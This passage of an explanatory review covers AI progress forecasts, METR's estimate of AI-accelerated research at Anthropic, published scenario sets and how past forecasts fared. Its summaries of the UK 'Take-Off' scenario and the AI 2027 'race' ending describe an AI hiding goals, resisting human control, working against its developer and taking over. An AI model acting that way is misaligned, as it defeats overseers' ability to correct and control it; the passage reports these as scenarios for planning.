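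Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

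### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, estimates that their labour has become about ten times as productive. Each of the estimate's three steps depends on an assumption.

The calculation starts from effective compute. Cotra assumes that training computation has kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. Let a be the overall pace relative to the old one, and s the share of the old progress that came from algorithms, on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress must then have sped up by the factor

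m = 1 + (a − 1) / s

When a is 2, m is 3 if algorithms contributed half of the old progress, and 2.5 if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra gets the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

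research output = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power for experiments has also followed its earlier trend, labour must have risen by a factor of m², which is between 4 and 9.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 to reflect several months of this effect, but considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

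The table applies the first two steps to other values of the overall speed-up.

| Overall pace relative to before | Labour needed if algorithms gave half of earlier progress | Labour needed if they gave two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore becomes about 2 to 25 for research labour, even before adjusting for diminishing returns. The figure of 10 is a reasonable central guess, but it has not been measured.

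Weighting labour and computing power equally is another weak point. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one half, a 2.5-fold increase in research output would need only four times the labour. With an exponent of one-third, it would need nearly 16 times. And if labour substituted for computing power as poorly as in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research output. If METR's estimate is right, either labour substitutes for computing power more easily than that, or Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments.

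Cotra compares tenfold labour to researchers getting ten days of work done for every day that passes outside, which is different from each researcher leading a team of ten. Hiring probably could not have achieved this speed-up, because large teams have to coordinate and each person still needs time to think and write.

Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but there are good reasons not to make too much of this. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR (2026) also ran its own survey that month, asking people how much AI increased the value of their work. They put the increase at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March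 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

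The News International (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reported a 29 November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer developments than the October report did. He may also have been using the term more loosely, for example to include engineers working faster with AI. The October report gave figures, so it deserves more weight as evidence about the period it covers.

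AI may have helped Google DeepMind's researchers considerably without much effect on the index. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling research labour makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. If algorithms contribute half of all progress, the overall pace rises by about 21%, a change so small that distinguishing it from noise would take a long run of data. The steady index is therefore compatible with a twofold increase in research labour, but hardly with a tenfold increase.

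### How the AI Futures Model works

The forecasts that changed most in November came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation of AI progress based on the growth of computing power, the supply of human researchers and the amount of research that AI can do. Some inputs come from data, but many are the forecasters' guesses. The group runs the simulation many times with different values to get a range of dates.

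The model divides the future into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The automated coder makes experiments quicker to carry out, but people still decide which ones are worth doing.

In the second stage, AI develops research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

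In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. As in the feedback formula, this becomes an explosion if research gets better faster than improvements get harder to find. In some simulations AI reaches superintelligence within months, and in others the explosion fizzles out until the company gets more computing power.

The forecasters originally used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, which required guessing how much faster than exponentially the horizons would grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this guess could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049, and recommended more direct measures such as uplift.

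By August the forecasters had added two alternatives, coding uplift and company revenue. The leading company's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, and the AI Futures Project assumed this relationship would continue. The group then guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

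### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In April 2025 the group forecast that an AI slightly stronger than the automated coder would arrive in 2027 or 2028. With a new model in December 2025, the group moved the date to 2032. The shift came more from a change in the modelling than from new data, since the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. METR's findings at Anthropic contradict this assumption.

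Forecast dates were already getting earlier before METR's report. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after several new models continued the fast growth in time horizons. In August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median moved from mid-2032 in December to January 2030 in August. Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts differed far more on late dates than early ones. Their 10th percentiles all fell in the first half of 2027, while their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

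Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold pace gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even the most aggressive version of their August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

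All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected it earliest, had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. This is the clearest case so far of evidence about acceleration shifting a forecast.

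They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's uplift grows faster with each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's own figures on research automation, extended | Late 2027 |
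| Self-reported labour uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolation of research taste is the most informative, because it does not assume any further acceleration. If the pace that METR measured continues, a superhuman researcher still arrives in 2027. The February date is the least convincing, because in a typical simulation that fits the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. An early evaluation by P-Zero Research did find that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to fit a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the full model gave later dates.

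These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. A slowdown is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for one in September.

Other people revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that AI would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3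 times in 2026.

### Was one report enough?

A forecaster who had taken the August model literally should have revised less. Suppose the prior chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 was 4%, and METR was five times as likely to publish these findings if the speed-up was real as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

If the findings were 20 times as likely with a 1.7-fold speed-up as without one, the probability of that speed-up would rise from 4% to about 45%. Accepting it as the most likely explanation therefore requires either very strong evidence or doubts about the model that produced the 4%. Lifland and colleagues doubt the model and discuss several possible faults, without reaching strong conclusions. But if the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows from one, and discarding the simulations that failed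 to predict the speed-up doesn't fix a mistake that all of them share.

Mowshowitz argues that the report should have surprised people less because the information was already available. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. On this view, many forecasters should have made their November revisions in the summer. Mowshowitz still thinks that some revised too much. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

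Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an initial summary, then became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is a different quantity. In Cotra's formula, the labour needed is m² divided by the factor by which computing power for experiments exceeds its old path. If that factor were 2, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2 and 4.5. The feedback from AI would then be weaker than it looks, and future progress would depend more on how quickly the company could keep adding chips.

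This objection conflicts with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether METR gave enough weight to experiments. Monthly figures for how much computing power Anthropic uses on experiments would help settle this, but they would also be useful to competitors.

Tadepalli's other objection would hold even if METR is right about everything. The AI Futures Model assumes that automated AI research will lead to AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything. People who expect slow progress usually dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that better algorithms can't supply. An automated researcher might improve a training method overnight, but learning how patients respond to a treatment over five years would still take five years. METR's evidence comes from AI research and well-specified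 tasks, so it gives these people little reason to change their minds about other kinds of work.

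## Written scenarios of the years to 2030 and 2035

People who have to plan for advanced AI often use scenarios, which are written descriptions of how the future could unfold. Scenarios can address questions that would remain open even if we knew when the first superhuman AI researcher would arrive, such as whether companies would keep it to themselves or sell access to it, and whether governments would restrict it or race to deploy it. Most published sets contain several contrasting futures without probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells one story in detail and presents it as a forecast.

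### From uncertainties to storylines

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how such scenarios are made. The office, which advises the British government, built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties that were important and hard to predict, such as AI capability and geopolitics, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed combinations whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

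The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so these are not the five most likely futures, and their selection does not imply that each has a one-in-five chance.

### The OECD's four classes for 2030

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a simpler design in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), where the scenarios differ mainly in the pace of progress. The report draws on interviews with nine experts and on evidence up to October 2025. The task lengths it gives are for software engineering tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate.

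| Class | Task length in mid-2030 | Assumption | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Plateau at twice the 2025 level | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Doubling time stays constant | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | Each doubling is 10% faster | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

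If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 resembles that of 2025. It quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and needs detailed prompts and checking. This could happen if larger models and more reasoning training stopped producing gains and no new idea replaced them, or if investment collapsed. If progress only slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take hours or days, while people still supply the context and review important decisions. Researchers would have found most of the easy improvements, and lower returns would make investors less willing to pay for bigger training runs.

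If progress continues, AI does many month-long professional tasks that are entirely digital, while people set only the overall direction. It still has trouble learning new skills after its release and coping with complicated physical settings. This scenario requires that scaling keep working or that researchers find innovations as important as those of the past decade. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals. Robots do complex work in many industries, though they mostly lag behind people. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to take a combination of continued scaling, new breakthroughs and growing help from AI in AI research. They treat superintelligence as a variant of this class of scenarios.

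GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If that doubles every seven months from October 2025, it reaches about 584 hours in mid-2030. That is 24 days around the clock but three and a half months of working time, so the third class seems more ambitious than it looks in the table. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches around 45 working years by mid-2030. "More than a month" is correct, but it doesn't show how different the last two classes are.

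The OECD's figure for stalled progress was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was 12 hours, three times as long. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four classes. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, with low confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the OECD's research and treats a similar range as plausible. The two publications aren't independent, since Bengio was also one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD.

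### The UK's five scenarios and "Take-Off"

For its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science treated AI's effect on jobs as a separate uncertainty from AI adoption, bringing the total to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high distribution score means many companies and countries can build leading systems, and a high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

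| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

There are three capability trajectories. At a score of 1, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks but is still substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. At 3, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can automate most remote work. At 5, it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

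The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have nearly the same AI but very different labour markets, so a forecast of capability alone would not distinguish between them. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, competition pushes companies to automate whole roles.

In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid recursive self-improvement, and AI surpasses experts from 2029. It learns continuously and can pursue goals over any length of time. A partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets them about six months later. The leading AI acquires hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China, and they give it control of critical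 systems. Even in this scenario, clinical trials still have bottlenecks, and the automation of physical work lags behind that of office work.

Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. An official who compares it with Slow Burn therefore can't tell which dangers come from fast progress and which from the arms race. A second fast scenario, with good security and more cooperation, would have been more useful than a second slow one.

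The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. A retraining scheme designed for Slow Burn, for example, would have to help a limited number of junior workers. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people replaced by AI find new jobs, and the same scheme would probably be far too small. Officials can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, a method the office calls backcasting.

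### *AI 2027*: one story with two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on 3 April 2025. They wrote a first draft one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded it and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a developing situation, and on comments from more than 100 people.

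The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI takes over coding, which speeds up the company's research. By autumn, OpenBrain has an AI that is better at AI research than its best human researchers, and by around the end of the year this leads to superintelligence. The AI Futures Model, which some of the same forecasters built later, has the same sequence.

The two endings split after OpenBrain finds evidence that its AI researcher is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the AI because it fears losing its lead over China. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the AI down and trains models whose reasoning people can follow. It still builds superintelligence, but a small group of people stays in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first,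 then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. This design is better than the UK's for examining a single decision because the technology is the same until the stories split.

AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but its writers chose 2027 because it was their mode for AGI, the single most likely year. It was never their median, and they added a note in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest of the probability spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability only passes 50% in 2030. A scenario set in the most likely year can therefore show AGI arriving before its writers' median date.

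### Who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, let the people it surveyed choose the scenario. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had two scales for the world of 2035. The first was the number of actors able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens. The second was governance, from common rules with enforcement to a separate framework in each major country. The two scales define four worlds, such as "Contested Hegemony", in which a few actors can build frontier AI and governance is fragmented.

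*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses that CFR collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent. 46% expected AI capability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread, with only 10% near the middle of the scale. These figures imply that at least 26% expected fragmented governance with concentrated capability, the scenario called Contested Hegemony, and at least 34% expected fragmented governance with widespread capability.

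In its July summary of the results, CFR suggests that the split over capability reflects two views of the technology. In one, performance keeps depending on ever more data and computing power, so frontier AI stays too expensive for most countries. In the other, new algorithms or chips make it cheap enough for many more actors to build. This explanation is plausible, but the survey had no question that would test it. Answers also varied by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

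The survey provides little information about the pace of progress. CFR defined the frontier as whatever is technically possible at the time, so someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects superintelligence could give the same answer. CFR also asked how seven events would change people's estimates, including a treaty, a US–China conflict and the nationalisation of a leading AI company, but did not include the automation of AI research. The respondents were mainly foreign policy experts, and only 39% of those who rated their familiarity with the technical side of AI chose one of the top two of five levels.

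### Where the scenarios start and how fast they go

The OECD and UK sets differ in what counts as slow. Progress slows after 2025 in the OECD's second class, but only after 2028 in both of the UK's slow scenarios, and the UK set has no plateau. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since the Government Office for Science could already cite the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. But two more years of fast progress is a strong assumption for the most cautious scenario in a set. CFG's *The future of AI*, another set of five, does include a new "AI winter", a period in which progress and investment dry up.

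At the fast end, the OECD describes AI with human-level cognitive abilities by 2030, Take-Off describes AI surpassing experts from 2029, and *AI 2027* describes superintelligence about two years before that. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts are closer to *AI 2027* than to Take-Off, though many forecasters think they are too early. Still, the Government Office for Science meant its scenarios to stretch officials' assumptions, and its fastest one is now slower than the progress that some serious forecasters consider about as likely as not.

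The OECD also assumed the speed of the acceleration, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Estimates of the returns to research lie on both sides of 1, so the same method could just as easily have produced a milder or much sharper acceleration.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely. If a storyline has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of

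0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has an 11% chance of happening in full. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vaguer one that would be true whenever the detailed one is, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *AI 2027* is more likely than an official report to mislead readers in this way, because Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it in an engaging style. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only one of many possible futures. Readers can reduce this risk by judging each claim separately. For example, AI could automate AI research in 2027 even if both of the scenario's endings are wrong.

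Concrete detail also has the advantage that other people can check it later. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted export controls on AI chips, training runs that cost $100 million, and models that reason step by step.

Sets without probabilities have the opposite problem, because no outcome can count against a set in which everything from a plateau to superintelligence is plausible. The Government Office for Science replies that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which more data cannot resolve. That goes too far, since METR's data from one company moved several forecasts by a year or more.

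Sarma and colleagues give a better defence in their RAND review. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could treat fast AI progress in the same way. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage in a world like Take-Off, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of such a world is above

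10 / 500 = 2%

An official doesn't need to know whether the probability is 5% or 30%, but someone still has to judge that it is above 2%, and scenarios without probabilities don't help with that. The threshold is higher for expensive measures, so the disagreements between forecasters matter there.

The review also finds that forecasting is immature. No predictions of AGI have resolved, so forecasters can't use them to check their calibration, and nobody has systematically and independently tested the most influential models. Sarma and colleagues think that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show what their decisions would change. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a projected timeline would shift under a different investment policy. In exercises from 2024 that they cite, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they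 defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises show that scenarios can influence decisions, but not that they improve them. Although the review advises preparing for a range of futures, it largely assumes that current trends persist and doesn't develop a scenario in which progress stagnates.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects by itself and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both would be hard to observe, because METR already struggles to measure tasks that long and AI companies hold the best evidence about automated research. If governments want to use these triggers, they will need tests with longer tasks and regular access to company data before AI reaches those levels.

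## How recent forecasts compare with what happened

It is too early to score forecasts of AGI, but many predictions about 2025 and 2026 already have results. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much AI companies would earn. Those who expected little visible effect on economic growth or employment have been right so far.

### The LEAP panel's short-term forecasts

Todd, who is also a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts from the panel with what had happened by October 2026.

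| Question | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts 75%, public 50%, both by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard problems) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours, for a model from April 2026 |
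| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro score comes from only 15 hard problems, of which the best model solved eight.

The time-horizon forecasts, made in spring 2026, were the most recent and at first looked only slightly low. But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably between eight and 15 hours, depending on the slope of METR's curve. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would also be at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, which had a median of 24 hours. These comparisons are rough because METR has changed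 its tasks since both forecasts.

Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison, as they had before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated language models on three benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. They tend to start from historical rates of change, which probably works better in geopolitics, where most things change slowly.

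Some of researchers' past forecasts were about right, and others were too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back in 2023 at 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists had forecast in 2016, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasts from the 2022 round of the same survey were less accurate. Respondents expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

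Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most but still much too low. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated every percentage point as equally hard to gain.

FrontierMath scores clearly illustrate the second mistake. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line for nine more months gives 66%. But benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem, p / (1 − p), grow by a constant factor each month. The odds had grown 33-fold in 13 months, and the same pace for another nine months gives 88%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could therefore have come close to the actual 94% without assuming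 any acceleration.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

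A median of 2054, 30 years away, would still have implied a 4% chance of a solution in the first 21 months if the chance had been the same every year. Todd, who follows the field closely, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts' forecast has a better Brier score than Todd's (0.16 compared with 0.86, where lower is better), but it also allowed 13 more years for the event to happen.

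Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. The gap remains, but it is smaller than Todd expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved, or helped people solve, ten of the 49 open problems that FrontierMath includes alongside its ordinary questions. AI solved five of the ten alone. The solutions include one of the three problems that the proposers had classed as breakthroughs, and a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃, which mathematicians had long sought. The success rate of about one in five is far below the 94% for problems with known answers, but mathematicians had tried and failed to solve all 49 of the open problems.

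By May 2026, AI had just disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and it was clear to some mathematicians that progress would continue. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a commentary on the result, includes a bet that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau, which proved correct within four months.

### Forecasts for 2025

Respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, predicted benchmark results much more accurately. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the accuracy of their forecasts.

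| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
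| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of this accuracy came from the survey's timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 had already scored by the end of 2024.

Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many had assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, and the survey's starting figure was partly out of date. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, while threefold growth would have given only $19 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

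Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Similar accuracy is possible because people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree in this way. A year of benchmark results therefore does little to show whose date is right.

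### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly checked its AI 2027 scenario against actual events. For each quantity, its forecasters divide the actual pace of change by the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026. A note in July raised this estimate to 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70% to 90%.

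The scenario has AI take over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, this would take 21/p months, so it would happen in December 2027 at 65%, August 2027 at 75% and March 2027 at 90%.

The results behind the single figure vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, reached only 74.5%. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

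The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February the average across categories was 58% to 66%, while the median across individual predictions was 84%. The August review dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, which may explain part of the later increase.

AI's contribution to AI research was behind schedule in both reviews. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario's prediction looked too slow by November, after looking much too fast in August. People can easily misgrade a forecast when what it predicts is hard to observe.

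The scenario was less accurate about how people would respond. In it, China merges its AI projects and gives them priority for computing power in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues found no sign that this had happened. They say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. The AI Digest respondents also expected the public to worry more than it did.

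### Company leaders

Todd finds that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September it had marked as missed all three of the company leaders' predictions it had graded, which were all for 2025. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human.

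The two verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger grades against a deadline, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so Amodei's prediction seems to have come true late, at least for those companies, while Musk's still hasn't come true. The Ledger also picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people would say in a survey.

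The oldest failed forecast in the Ledger is by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The Ledger grades Hinton on the number of radiologists, which is a fair test of his advice but doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

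### Why small economic effects were easier to predict

Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Some studies find fewer young people employed in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Karger and colleagues judge that the effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

This is compatible with the surprising growth in revenue. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so even if all the customers were American, $100 billion would be only about a third of one percent of it.

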